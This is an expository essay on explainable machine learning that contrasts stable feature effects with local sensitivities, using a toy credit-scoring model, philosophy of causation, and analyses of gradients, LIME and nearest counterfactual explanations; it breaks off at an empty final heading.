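# Stable Feature Effects and Local Sensitivities in Explanations of Model Predictions

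## Features, interventions and effects on a prediction

An explanation of a prediction is a statement of why a model produced a particular output for a given input. Such explanations accompany automated decisions about loans, jobs and university places, where the model is often too complex for anyone to find the reasons by inspecting it. Most are claims that a feature influenced the output, for example that the applicant's income or the length of the loan affected the score. The evidence is usually that the output changed when someone altered the feature, or that someone calculated it would.

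A feature can push the output the same way for nearly every input and over nearly any change, or it can matter only for one small adjustment to one input. These two cases can look exactly alike at a single input, so an effect observed there may or may not hold for other inputs or for other changes to the same input.

### Terms

A *model* here is a fixed function f that takes a list of values and returns one number, such as a score or a probability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the same set-up and adds a data distribution, which describes how often each kind of input occurs. To make a decision with the model, someone compares its output with a threshold. A *feature* is a variable whose influence on the model's output is under study. It is usually an input, such as income, but it can also be an intermediate quantity that a neural network computes.

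An *intervention* sets a feature to a chosen value while the rest of the computation runs normally. For an input feature, the experimenter replaces one entry in the input list and runs the model again. For an internal feature, the experimenter overwrites a value partway through the computation and lets the later steps continue. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. Replacing the internal state at one layer and counting refusals shows whether that intervention changes refusal on the tested prompts, but not whether it would have the same effect on a new kind of prompt.

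The *background* of an intervention consists of the values of all the other features. A *local effect* is the change in the output when one feature changes in a stated way at one input. For an input x, a feature j and a new value a,

local effect = f(x with feature j set to a) − f(x).

The local effect depends on the input (and so on the background) and on the new value. For very small changes, dividing the local effect by the size of the change gives the slope of f in that feature at that input.

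The *scope* of a claimed effect is the set of inputs and interventions over which it holds. A *stable effect*, or causal regularity, keeps its sign and roughly its size over a wide, stated scope. Stability is a matter of degree, both in how wide the scope is and in how much the size varies. A *local sensitivity* is a response to a particular change at a particular input, and it may or may not hold elsewhere. The two can overlap, because anyone who tests a stable effect at one input will observe a local sensitivity there. It is then an open question whether that response holds over a wider scope.

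In statistics, an *estimand* is the exact quantity that a method or study is meant to estimate. Joshi and colleagues argue that claims about the inner workings of models need a stated estimand. "The effect of income" is not specific enough, because it could mean, for example, the change in this applicant's score if income rises by 0.1 or the average change over all applicants if income rises by 0.1. These are different estimands and can have different values.

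*Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* (Watson, 2022) takes a weak criterion for calling a feature a cause of a prediction from the philosopher James Woodward. The explanation must be accurate, the feature's actual value must yield the actual output, and at least one other value would have to yield a different output. A feature can therefore meet the criterion even if the claim holds for only one applicant and one change in value. Reporting it as a cause is then correct, but extending that claim to other cases may be a mistake.

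An analyst can observe these effects on the model's output by changing each input, provided that the model is fixed, deterministic and open to queries. Querying the model cannot show whether a higher income makes a borrower more likely to repay, because that is an effect on the borrower's actual behavior.

### A small credit-scoring model

Suppose a lender scores applications on four features. Income x1, loan length x2 and account age x3 each lie between 0 and 1. In the population of applicants they are uniform, meaning that every value in the range is equally likely, and independent, meaning that none of them carries information about the others. Loan type g is 1 for a secured loan and 0 for an unsecured one, with equal probability. The score is

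f = 0.3·x1 + 0.4·(2g − 1)·x2 + s(x3),

and the lender approves loans at 0.44 or above. The factor 2g − 1 equals +1 for secured loans and −1 for unsecured ones. The function s is a narrow spike: it rises linearly from 0 at 0.50 to 0.1 at 0.51, falls back to 0 at 0.52, and is 0 everywhere else.

The spike stands in for the odd local structure that flexible models can have, though no credit officer would design it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) plots the decision boundary of a random forest, a popular kind of model for tabular data. In that plot, a modest increase in hours worked changes the decision to favourable, and a larger increase changes it back.

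Suppose an applicant has x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0.5, g = 1 and x3 = 0.505. Income adds 0.15, loan length adds 0.20 and account age adds 0.05, so the score is 0.40. This is 0.04 below the approval threshold, so the lender refuses the loan. Changing any one of the three numerical features could close that gap, but the three features affect the score in different ways at other input values.

Income has slope 0.3 across the whole input space, so an increase of 0.1 adds 0.03 to any applicant's score, regardless of their starting income or the values of their other features.

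Loan length has a slope of +0.4 for this applicant, so increasing it by 0.1 raises the score to exactly 0.44. For an otherwise identical applicant with an unsecured loan, the same increase lowers the score by 0.04. The effect is consistent within each loan type, so a general claim about it can be true if it specifies the type. The average slope over the whole population is zero, although no applicant has a slope of zero.

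Account age has slope 10 here, more than thirty times the slope of income. An increase of 0.004 is enough for approval. An increase of 0.01 moves the applicant past the top of the spike to a point where s is again 0.05, so the score is unchanged, and an increase of 0.02 lowers the score to 0.35. So even for this one person, the sign of the effect depends on the size of the change. Across all inputs, the slope is 10 or −10 inside the band from 0.50 to 0.52 and zero for the other 98%. A person outside the band could still gain up to 0.1 from a jump that lands inside it, which is why a scope has to list interventions as well as inputs. If an analyst draws an old and a new account age at random, the two give the same score about 96% of the time.

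| Feature | Slope at the applicant | Slope at other inputs | New values that bring this applicant approval, with nothing else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (x1) | 0.3 | 0.3 everywhere | about 0.633 and above |
| Loan length (x2) | +0.4 | +0.4 if secured, −0.4 if unsecured | 0.6 and above |
| Account age (x3) | 10 | 10 or −10 between 0.50 and 0.52, 0 for the other 98% | 0.509 to 0.511 |

A ranking by slope puts account age first; a ranking by the range of values that would help puts it last.

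Whether a feature has a stable effect also depends on which output is being explained. Income has the same effect on every applicant's score, but not on every applicant's decision. An unsecured application can score at most 0.40, with the highest income, the shortest loan and an account age at the top of the spike, so raising income never turns an unsecured refusal into an approval.

### Why the difference matters

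In the United States, a creditor who turns someone down must send a notice listing the principal reasons. An auditor may have to check whether those were the real reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine how to test such a list against the creditor's model. Anyone designing a test has to choose which other inputs to compare the applicant with, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The paper shows that published tests make these choices differently and can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

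Because of the spike, two auditors can measure correctly and still disagree about whether "account too new" is an accurate reason to give in the notice. An auditor who compares the applicant with an otherwise identical person whose account age is 0.509 will confirm the reason, since that person gets the loan. An auditor who substitutes account ages from the general population will find that nearly all of them lower the score to 0.35, and will conclude that account age counted in the applicant's favour. On Shanklin and colleagues' account, the purpose of the notice and the rules that govern it have to justify the choice of comparison, because the general demand for accuracy doesn't settle it. The result for loan length depends on which files are audited. An audit of secured files alone would find that longer loans raise scores, and an average over all files would find no effect. Neither would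 show that the model lowers unsecured borrowers' scores for longer loans.

People who receive a refusal want to know what to do. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old applicant with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in an account. The bank advises her to raise the balance to $14,000, so she plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. She may also assume that the bank would give similar applicants similar advice. The advice is a true statement about one change at one input, but it doesn't guarantee that any of these assumptions hold.

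In the running example, advice to extend the account age to 0.509 is poor because extending it further undoes the benefit, and because the same advice is useless to most other people. Advice about income is better. If the applicant raises income to 0.634 and nothing else changes, the lender approves. But accounts grow older while people save. Once account age passes 0.52, the applicant loses the 0.05 from the spike, the score falls to 0.39, and the lender refuses again. Approval now requires an income of 0.8. The effect of income on the score has not changed, but approval at an income of 0.634 depended on the other features staying the same.

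*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) provides evidence that the gap between reasons and useful advice arises with models trained on real data. It examines the common practice of telling refused applicants which features weighed most. For one person refused by a model trained on a public credit dataset, the top four features in a standard importance ranking either could not be changed, like age, or could not produce an approval by themselves. Changing either monthly income or a variable for multiple credit lines could have produced one. Cheon and colleagues propose measuring, for each feature, the share of feasible changes to it that lead to approval. If every value from 0 to 1 is feasible and equally likely, the shares for the running applicant are about 37% for income, 40% for loan length and 0.2% for account age. Even when a feature's share is high, changing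 it further can reverse an approval. In one of their toy models, a person with three existing loans is refused, but would be approved with two, refused with one and approved with none.

European law has come close to requiring explanations to state scope. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman whom a mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. It also held that a complex formula, or a detailed account of every step, would not be concise and intelligible enough. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted more, including the exact intervals over which different data for a factor receive the same value. For account age in the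 running example, those intervals would show the same value from 0 to 0.50 and from 0.52 to 1, so the applicant could see how little there was to pursue. The sentence "a slightly older account would have brought approval" accurately describes a variation that would have changed the result, but it would give the applicant the opposite impression.

Developers and regulators often also want to predict how the model will treat inputs that nobody has tried yet. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) formalize this goal in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They start with all the models that a user considers possible and that give the observed output at the input in question, then keep only those that would also have received the same explanation. The explanation is informative if, on a random sample of other inputs, the smaller set of models allows fewer patterns of predictions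 than the larger one. They prove that several widely used kinds of explanation are uninformative in this sense when the user can assume no limit on the model's complexity. Explanations that carry a guarantee about a whole region around the input can still be informative in that case.

For any finite sample of other inputs, one can change the model within a tiny neighbourhood of the original input to give it any slope there, without changing any prediction in the sample. In the running example, flattening the spike reduces the slope in account age at x3 = 0.505 from 10 to 0 but leaves the scores of 98% of inputs unchanged. A tester who draws 100 applicants at random has a 13% chance of drawing none from inside the band, and so of being unable to tell the two models apart.

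The proof also shows that a slope at one input constrains nearby predictions if the user knows in advance that slopes cannot change faster than some fixed rate. The user cannot learn that limit from the slope itself. In this example, the claim that income has slope 0.3 everywhere is safe because the formula is given. An analyst who had measured 0.3 for this one applicant, and knew nothing else about the model, would have no more reason to extend that figure to other people than to extend the figure of 10.

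## What makes a causal relation stable

Philosophers asked whether a causal effect found in one case carries over to others well before anyone asked this about credit models. Woodward (2006), in *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, calls a causal claim *sensitive* if it holds in the actual circumstances but would fail in modestly different ones, and *insensitive* to the extent that it would still hold in them. The idea comes from David Lewis, who observed that an effect that depends on its cause generally also depends on much else.

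### Sensitive and insensitive causes

Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and the bottle shatters. If she had thrown a moment earlier, or on a colder or windier day, the rock would still have broken it. Now suppose Suzy throws nothing, but Billy has promised to break the bottle with a rock if, and only if, she scratches her nose. She scratches it, Billy throws, and the bottle shatters. The shattering depends on the scratch, because without it the bottle would have stayed whole. But that dependence would vanish if Billy had stayed at home or had never made the promise. Without further explanation, the claim that Suzy's scratching her nose caused the bottle to shatter would be puzzling, and Woodward attributes part of the puzzlement to this sensitivity to circumstances. A causal relation can still be stable when it has many intermediate steps. A shot through the heart, for example, kills through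 many physiological changes, but very little could interrupt them.

A causal claim of this kind rests on two conditionals. The *presence counterfactual* is that the effect would occur if the cause did, and the *absence counterfactual* is that the effect would not occur if the cause did not. On Lewis's theory, the presence counterfactual is automatically true once both events have happened, so the absence counterfactual determines whether the effect depended on the cause. Woodward argues that the presence counterfactual matters more for sensitivity. It may be trivially true in the actual circumstances, but that does not guarantee it would hold in others.

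The evidence for this weighting comes from cases in which the two conditionals differ. In one of Lewis's examples, he writes a strong letter of recommendation that wins someone a job. The other candidates end up in different jobs and cities, where they meet different partners and have children who would not otherwise have existed. One distant descendant, N, eventually dies. The absence counterfactual is robust, since in most situations where Lewis writes no letter, N never exists and so never dies, but the presence counterfactual is fragile. If N's great-grandfather had spent a little less time in the bar where he met N's great-grandmother, Lewis would have written the same letter and N would never have lived. Woodward reports that every audience laughed at the claim that the letter caused N's death.

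The laughter may instead arise because "caused N's death" normally suggests that N could have survived, not that N might never have been born. Woodward answers that "caused N's birth" sounds odd too. A second pair of examples avoids the problem. It is strange to say that Woodward wrote his essay because no large meteor hit him, although he would not have written it if one had. If a meteor had killed him, it would be natural to say that the meteor caused the essay not to exist. Both claims involve the same two conditionals with their roles swapped, and the causal claim sounds natural only when the presence counterfactual is the robust one.

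One reason to care about stability is that someone who wants to bring about an outcome can often control the cause but not the background, and may not even know what the background is. Woodward imagines a murderer choosing between a poison that kills in almost any circumstances and one that kills only in special circumstances. The murderer may do better with the first, even if the second is deadlier in those special circumstances. The refused applicant in the running example has a similar choice between an income of 0.634, which is enough only at the present account age, and one of 0.8, which is enough at any account age if the loan stays the same. An applicant who can't predict how old the account will be when they reapply should aim for 0.8.

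Sensitivity comes in degrees. Lack of oxygen causes death under almost any conditions a person could be in. A doctor's failure to give a patient medicine causes death less dependably, since the disease might have been milder or a colleague might have stepped in. Ranking such cases requires deciding which departures from the actual circumstances count as modest, and Woodward offers no single measure. For a driver who skids at 60 miles an hour, 55 is a smaller departure than 30. Taking away Billy's promise seems a smaller change than adding a steel barrier in front of the bottle. Which changes matter also depends on the subject. Economists ignore the fact that brain surgery would disrupt their generalizations, but they take it seriously if a change in relative costs would disrupt them.

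Judging which changes are far-fetched is partly subjective. Woodward responds by stating which changes are being considered. Two people may disagree about whether a steel barrier is far-fetched, but they can agree that the rock would not break a bottle behind it. This works particularly well for a predictive model, because an analyst can enter the changed input and see the result.

### Three dimensions of stability

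Sensitivity in this sense concerns only the background. An effect can also fail because someone changes the cause by a different amount, which Woodward treats separately as a question of *invariance*. A relation is invariant over a range if it correctly predicts what happens when an intervention sets the cause to any value in that range.

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, made invariance the basis of an account of explanatory depth. One of their examples is an equation for the height of a plant:

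height = a1·(water) + a2·(fertilizer) + error.

The equation explains something if the plant's height would change as predicted for at least some changes in water and fertilizer. But it doesn't explain very much, since it would fail if, for instance, a gardener poured the whole season's water on the plant on the last day. A theory of plant physiology would also cover that case, and so would explain more. On this account, a generalization has to pass a low threshold to explain anything, and above that threshold explanations vary in depth.

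Hitchcock and Woodward also consider formulas that give the right answer only at scattered points, such as a wildly oscillating curve that passes through several correct values by luck. They propose that an explanatory relation should hold for every new value in some neighbourhood of the actual one. In the running example, the claim that the score rises at a rate of 10 per unit of account age passes this test because it holds for every new value between 0.50 and 0.51. It is therefore a genuine explanation, but it covers only a hundredth of the feature's range. The claim that the score changes with loan length at a rate of 0.4 holds from 0 to 1.

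When the background varies, account age has a stable effect and loan length does not. The effect of loan length reverses if the loan is unsecured. Account age contributes to the score separately from the other features, so moving it from 0.505 to 0.509 adds 0.04 at any income and for any length and type of loan. Stability under changes of background is therefore not enough by itself. Hitchcock and Woodward make a related point, that almost any true generalization would survive a change in the price of tea in China. Income has a stable effect both when the background changes and when income itself changes.

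The remaining dimension is breadth, the kinds of cases a claim covers. Hitchcock and Woodward deny that a claim explains more just because it is about more things. Joining Galileo's law of falling bodies to a law about gases produces a broader statement, but it adds nothing to the explanation of why a stone took three seconds to fall. Likewise, a neural circuit found in both snails and humans need not provide deeper explanations than one found in a single species of snail. A broad claim can also be unstable under changes of background. If a lender happened to receive only secured applications, "longer loans raise scores" could be true of every file but still fail for an applicant who switched to an unsecured loan.

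Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, argue that breadth does matter, but that writers on stability have failed to distinguish it from another virtue, *guidance*. They call one claim broader than another if it holds in all the same background circumstances and in some further ones. "This gene causes risk-taking" is broader than "this gene causes bungee-jumping", because the bungee-jumping claim fails for anyone who can't afford the sport. A claim gives more guidance if it states the conditions it needs. "High levels of low-density cholesterol cause heart disease" gives more guidance than "high cholesterol causes heart disease" because it specifies the only kind of cholesterol that does the damage, although the two claims hold in exactly the same circumstances.

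Blanchard and colleagues read Hitchcock and Woodward's account of depth as giving credit for guidance but none for breadth. They think both are valuable, for different purposes. Broad claims spare users from checking each case, while guiding claims help them recognize when a relation is safe to rely on. The two can conflict. Suppose a treatment usually cures patients with one variant of a gene. Among patients with another variant, it cures some and harms others, and there is no simple way to describe which. "The treatment works for patients with the first variant" is safer to act on than "the treatment works", but it leaves out some people whom the treatment would have cured.

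The table applies all three dimensions to the credit-scoring model.

| Claim about the score | If other features change | If the feature itself changes by more | Applicants covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income raises it at a rate of 0.3 | Still holds | Holds from 0 to 1 | All |
| Loan length raises it at a rate of 0.4 | Reverses if the loan is unsecured | Holds from 0 to 1 | The half with secured loans |
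| Account age raises it at a rate of 10 | Still holds | Holds only from 0.50 to 0.51 | The 1% with account ages in that range |

Guidance about when a claim holds helps the loan-length claim much more than the account-age claim. Adding "for secured loans" makes the loan-length claim true of half the population, and a second clause about unsecured loans covers the rest. This turns a background condition into a variable in the generalization, which Hitchcock and Woodward regard as perhaps the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation. Newton's laws improve on Galileo's in the same way by including the planet's mass and radius, so they also apply on Mars. Adding "between 0.50 and 0.51" to the account-age claim makes it accurate too, but it is still useless to 99% of applicants.

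A claim can be sensitive only if it mentions just some of the relevant factors. If the analyst wrote out the whole formula for f, there would be no instability to report. Woodward accepts that a being with complete knowledge and unlimited powers of calculation would have little use for the concept of sensitivity. But people who receive explanations of predictions need it, because they almost always get a short claim about one or two features.

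### Every background or the average

How much variation across backgrounds can a claim tolerate and still count as causal? Philosophers argued about this for decades, mostly with examples about smoking. Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, set out a strict view, now known as *contextual unanimity*. In the version that Weinberger, in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising*, attributes to her, C causes E if and only if C raises the probability of E in every background K, where K fixes all the other causes of E except those that C itself brings about:

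P(E given C and K) > P(E given not-C and K), for every K.

The argument for looking within separate backgrounds begins with Simpson's paradox, in which an association that holds in a whole population disappears or reverses within each of its subgroups. Cartwright argued that, because of this, someone choosing a strategy can't rely on overall associations. For example, buyers of a certain life insurance policy may live longer than other people even though buying the policy doesn't lengthen their lives.

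The philosopher Ellery Eells gave another argument for unanimity. Suppose that smoking protects people who exercise from heart attacks and endangers people who don't. If the average effect determines whether smoking causes heart attacks, then the answer depends on how many people exercise. Eells thought that a causal law should not vary with such accidental facts about a population, and called average effect "a sorry excuse for a causal concept".

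Dupré (1990), in *Probabilistic Causality*, replies with a case in which strictness seems absurd. He imagines that smoking lowers the risk of lung cancer for a small minority of people with an unusual constitution. Under unanimity, it would then be false that smoking causes lung cancer, and since nobody can rule out such a minority, nobody would have good reason to believe that it does. Eells would call smoking a "mixed" cause in the whole population and a positive one among people without the anomaly. Dupré objects that researchers would then almost never know which population their claims are about. Thirty-one yes-or-no factors produce more than two billion possible backgrounds, a number he compares with the size of the human population. He adds that controlled experiments measure averages, so on the strict view the best available evidence would show almost nothing about causes.

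Dupré's alternative is to ask whether C raises the probability of E in a sample that represents the population. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique* writes this as a comparison of two sums over all backgrounds B, each weighted by how common it is:

Σ P(E given C and B)·P(B) > Σ P(E given not-C and B)·P(B).

We can apply both standards to loan length by using scores in place of probabilities. When half the applicants have secured loans, the average slope is zero, so longer loans don't raise scores by either standard. If 60% had secured loans, the average slope would be 0.08. Dupré would then say that longer loans raise scores in that population, and that it is useful additional information that they lower scores for the unsecured 40%. Eells would say that the effect is mixed in both populations.

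Strict unanimity is demanding when the output is a decision. Income fails Cartwright's test as a cause of approval because no income is high enough to get an unsecured application approved. Striking a match fails it as a cause of fire in the same way, because a match won't light without oxygen. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a weaker condition, that a cause must raise the probability of its effect in some backgrounds and lower it in none, and income meets it. None of these standards covers whether an effect holds for larger changes. Increasing account age from 0.505 to 0.509 raises the score by 0.04 in every background, which satisfies unanimity, but a change five times as large would lower the score.

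Weinberger thinks the dispute mixed up confounding, where something else produces the association between C and E, with variation in a genuine effect from case to case. Once researchers have dealt with confounding, they can estimate an average effect without bias, whether or not the effect varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly concludes that the two sides disagree about how to use the word "cause" and not about which factors are relevant. This seems right for a fixed model, where the analyst sets each feature directly and confounding need not arise. The analyst then doesn't have to choose between the standards, and can report the average together with any backgrounds found to reverse it. Dupré's arithmetic still applies, because the analyst can query any background, but a model with 31 binary features has too many to inspect one by one.

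### Generalizations in explanations of AI outputs

Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, applies these ideas to explainable AI, the field that develops explanations of model outputs. Buijsman defines an explanation of a model b's output for an input X1 as a generalization G that approximately matches b's output for X1 and for at least one other input X2 with a different output. A counterfactual by itself, such as "with a higher income you would have been approved", does not qualify, regardless of how an algorithm found it.

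Buijsman argues that a counterfactual explains only when it suggests a reasonable generalization. Suppose a baseball breaks a window. "If the ball had been slower, the window would not have broken" sounds like an explanation, because it suggests that glass breaks when something hits it fast enough. "If the Earth had been much more massive, the window would not have broken" is also true, since the ball would have dropped to the ground first, but it explains hardly anything to a listener who does not see why. Similarly, one image classifier labels a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but labels it correctly if the shovel is red or blue. "If the shovel had been red, the label would have been correct" leaves the listener wondering how the classifier treats yellow things in general.

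In the credit model, the statements "with an account age of 0.509 you would have been approved" and "with an income of 0.634 you would have been approved" have the same form and are both true. A listener would naturally generalize from the income statement that more income means a higher score, which is correct everywhere. They would also conclude from the account-age statement that older accounts score higher, which is wrong for nearly everyone. The two counterfactuals alone give the listener no way to tell which generalization holds.

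Buijsman holds that wider generalizations explain more, and that the widest ones extend to other models. For example, a classifier learned to recognize the tench, a kind of fish, by detecting human fingers, because most of its training photographs of tench showed someone holding the fish. One explanation is that models learn irrelevant features that happen to correlate with the right answer in the training data. The same explanation covers a recruitment system that rejects women who apply for engineering jobs. A developer can also use it to predict what would happen if the training photographs were different, which turns a background condition into a variable. The explanation therefore has more than the breadth over other objects that Hitchcock and Woodward dismissed. The widest explanation is not always the best, however. If a pigeon pecks at anything red, "it saw something red" is a better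 explanation than the narrower "it saw something scarlet", and also better than the wider "it saw something red, or got food, or felt a tickle".

A person contesting a single decision may have no use for a stable causal relation. Suppose the lender recorded the applicant's account age as 0.505 when it was really 0.510. With the correct value the score is 0.45, and the lender should have approved the loan. That counterfactual settles the complaint, because the complaint concerns only one input and one known change. A generalization would add nothing, and the accurate one, that account age makes no difference for most people, might even persuade the applicant to drop a justified appeal.

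The definition also has a weakness. Buijsman allows a minimal explanation to cover only one alternative case, so a "generalization" that only lists the scores at 0.505 and 0.510 would seem to qualify. The neighbourhood condition would exclude such a list, but it would still admit a rule that holds over a tiny interval. The case against bare counterfactuals is better understood as a point about depth, meaning that they support few further conclusions, though those few are enough for some purposes.

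Other complaints need more evidence. If the applicant argues that it is arbitrary to refuse someone with an account age of 0.505 and approve an otherwise identical person at 0.509, the argument is much stronger with the scores at 0.49 and 0.53, which show that the model doesn't reward older accounts in general. An applicant who plans to save and reapply needs to know what happens at other incomes and account ages. There is therefore no fixed point at which a local sensitivity becomes a stable effect. The effect of loan length is completely stable over secured applications but reverses over the full set. The effect of account age is stable for increases of up to 0.005 from the applicant's present value. Even income has a stable effect only on the score, not on the decision. A claim that any of these effects is stable is incomplete unless it specifies the range of inputs and changes, and the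 output, to which it applies.

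## What gradients, local surrogates and single counterfactuals show

Three common methods explain a prediction by examining the model around one input. One calculates the gradient, a second fits a simple formula to the model's predictions for nearby inputs, and a third searches for the nearest input with a different outcome. In their usual form, none of them gives the range over which its result holds. For the refused applicant, all three can put account age first without error.

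### The gradient at a point

The gradient of a model at an input x is the list of its slopes there, one for each feature. Computing it requires only the input and a model that is smooth there. For a neural network, software can compute every slope in one pass. If an analyst can only query the model, they can approximate each slope by changing that feature slightly and measuring how much the output changes. The applicant's slopes are 0.3 for income, 0.4 for loan length and 10 for account age. Loan type has no slope because it takes only two values, though switching it to unsecured would lower the score from 0.40 to 0.

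The predicted score is the current score plus the sum of each slope multiplied by the proposed change in its feature. For account age, the prediction fails when the change is larger than 0.005. After an increase of 0.015, the predicted score is 0.55, but the actual score is 0.35. The slope doesn't show where the prediction fails, because it would be 10 whether the line continued for 0.005 or for half the feature's range.

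A larger slope also doesn't show that one feature matters more than another. If the lender recorded account age on a scale from 0 to 100, its slope would be 0.1 and it would rank last of the three, although the model would make the same decisions. A slope of zero doesn't show that a feature has no influence either, since an applicant just below the spike could still gain if the feature's value rose enough to reach it.

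### A linear fit to nearby inputs

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, replaces the model near one input with a simpler *surrogate*, usually a linear formula with few features. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a method that works for any classifier. LIME makes altered copies of the input, runs the model on each copy, and gives each a weight that falls with its distance from the original. It then finds the formula g that minimizes the weighted squared error,

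Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²),

where the sum runs over the copies z, D is a distance and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. A further condition limits the number of features in g. The explanation consists of g's coefficients.

Each coefficient is roughly an average slope. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal et al., 2021) proves this for a version of LIME that works directly on continuous features. If both methods use the same Gaussian distribution, that version's expected result matches that of SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over randomly perturbed copies of the input. The Gaussian's width therefore determines which slopes enter the average.

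Suppose an analyst draws very many copies evenly from the credit model's whole input space, including both loan types, and applies LIME's weights around the applicant. The coefficients are as follows.

| Width σ | Income | Loan length | Account age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 10.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.0001 |

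Only income has the same coefficient at every width. At a width of 0.01, the coefficient for account age is 3.0, but the slope is not 3.0 anywhere. About 52% of the weight falls on account ages where the slope is 10, 22% where it is −10, and the rest where it is zero. Loan length keeps its coefficient of 0.4 until the neighbourhood is wide enough to include unsecured loans. Account age, loan length or income can have the largest coefficient, depending on the width, and each fit is correct for its own neighbourhood.

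Gaudel and colleagues (2022), in *s-LIME*, found similar changes when they explained a random forest trained on a wine dataset. Raising the width from LIME's default of 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features. Reducing it to 0.1 made the coefficients zero, probably because hardly any copies kept enough weight to influence the fit. An analyst therefore can't rely on the smallest possible neighbourhood to make LIME return the gradient.

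The standard implementation of LIME for tabular data divides each feature's range into bins, four by default (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*). It then fits coefficients to whether each copy falls in the same bin as the original input. The coefficient for income therefore compares the applicant's bin with the other three. An income of 0.5 falls in the bin from 0.25 to 0.50, where scores are lower on average than in the other bins taken together, so the coefficient is −0.05. An income of 0.501 falls in the next bin, where the coefficient is +0.05. Someone who read these coefficients as slopes would conclude that the effect of income reverses at 0.5, although income raises every applicant's score at the same rate. The coefficient for account age is about 0.002 for everyone between 0.50 and 0.75.

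Garreau and von Luxburg also prove that, apart from sampling noise, the default implementation gives a coefficient of zero to any feature the model doesn't use. For a linear model, they prove that the coefficients are proportional to the model's own. But they also show that a coefficient can become zero at certain widths. In an experiment in their earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), two features with slopes of the same size received very different coefficients.

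No choice of width guarantees that a linear explanation is accurate everywhere. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves a "no free lunch" theorem about explanations that approximate a model near one input. However well such an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its maximum error in some other neighbourhood is at least as large as the smallest maximum error that any explanation of that kind could achieve over the whole input space. In the proof, this other neighbourhood is the straight line from the original input to the input where the explanation's error is largest. In the credit model, extending the slope of 10 to an account age of 1 gives a predicted score of 5.35 instead of 0.35. The theorem has limited practical importance because the neighbourhood with the large error may not matter to anyone. Its lower bound on the error is also zero when a simple formula fits the whole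 model.

Watson suggests examining how each coefficient and its standard error vary with the radius of the neighbourhood. If they change sharply, users should treat the linear explanation with caution or abandon it. The table above shows how the coefficients vary, and the pattern for income clearly differs from the pattern for account age.

A single LIME explanation can still suggest a pattern to check more widely. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the explanation gave weight to words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The pattern extended beyond that post, as "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

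### The nearest counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input that would have produced a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as a way to inform people about automated decisions without describing the model's internal logic. Their method takes an input x and a target output, and searches for a new input x' that minimizes

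λ·(f(x') − target)² + d(x, x').

The first term penalizes missing the target and the second penalizes distance from the original. The search increases λ until the output is close enough to the target. For d, they suggest dividing the absolute change in each feature by a measure of how much that feature varies in the data, then adding up the results. This tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features.

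The applicant's three numerical features vary equally in the population, so the nearest counterfactual is the one with the smallest total change. It raises account age by 0.004, to 0.509, which brings the score to exactly 0.44. Loan length alone would have to rise by 0.1, which is 25 times as much, and income alone by 0.133, which is 33 times as much. The counterfactual is correct, but it doesn't show that a larger increase in account age would also be enough, and an increase of 0.015 lowers the score.

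A feature can also influence the prediction without appearing in the counterfactual. Income and loan length contribute 0.35 of the applicant's 0.40, but neither appears in it. Wachter and colleagues similarly warn that although a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, the lack of such a change is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

Which counterfactual is nearest depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For one student whose predicted grade was slightly above average, they looked for the nearest inputs that would bring the prediction down to average. With ordinary squared distance, the nearest counterfactual lowered the student's earlier grade average from 3.1 to 1.5 and barely changed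 the exam score. With the distance they recommend, it kept the grade average the same and lowered the exam score from 39 to 34. Both counterfactuals describe the same network, but a student could easily draw opposite conclusions from them about whether earlier grades or exam scores matter more to its predictions.

Wachter and colleagues prefer counterfactuals to local linear fits partly because the slope of a linear fit can depend on the width of the range it covers. They compare a linear explanation to telling a driver which way is north, which is enough for a short trip, but on a longer one the road may double back. In their example, a curve with one input variable, the fitted line slopes up, slopes down or is flat depending on the range. Someone who wanted a score of −10 and followed the narrowest fit would choose an input that actually scores 91.5, whereas the counterfactual gives an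 input that works. They conclude that, of the two, only the counterfactual gives any indication of whether it is worth reapplying for a loan after a pay rise. This is right if the applicant's pay rises to the figure given in the counterfactual. For any other amount, the applicant has to assume something about the curve beyond that point, as the user of a linear fit does.

### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

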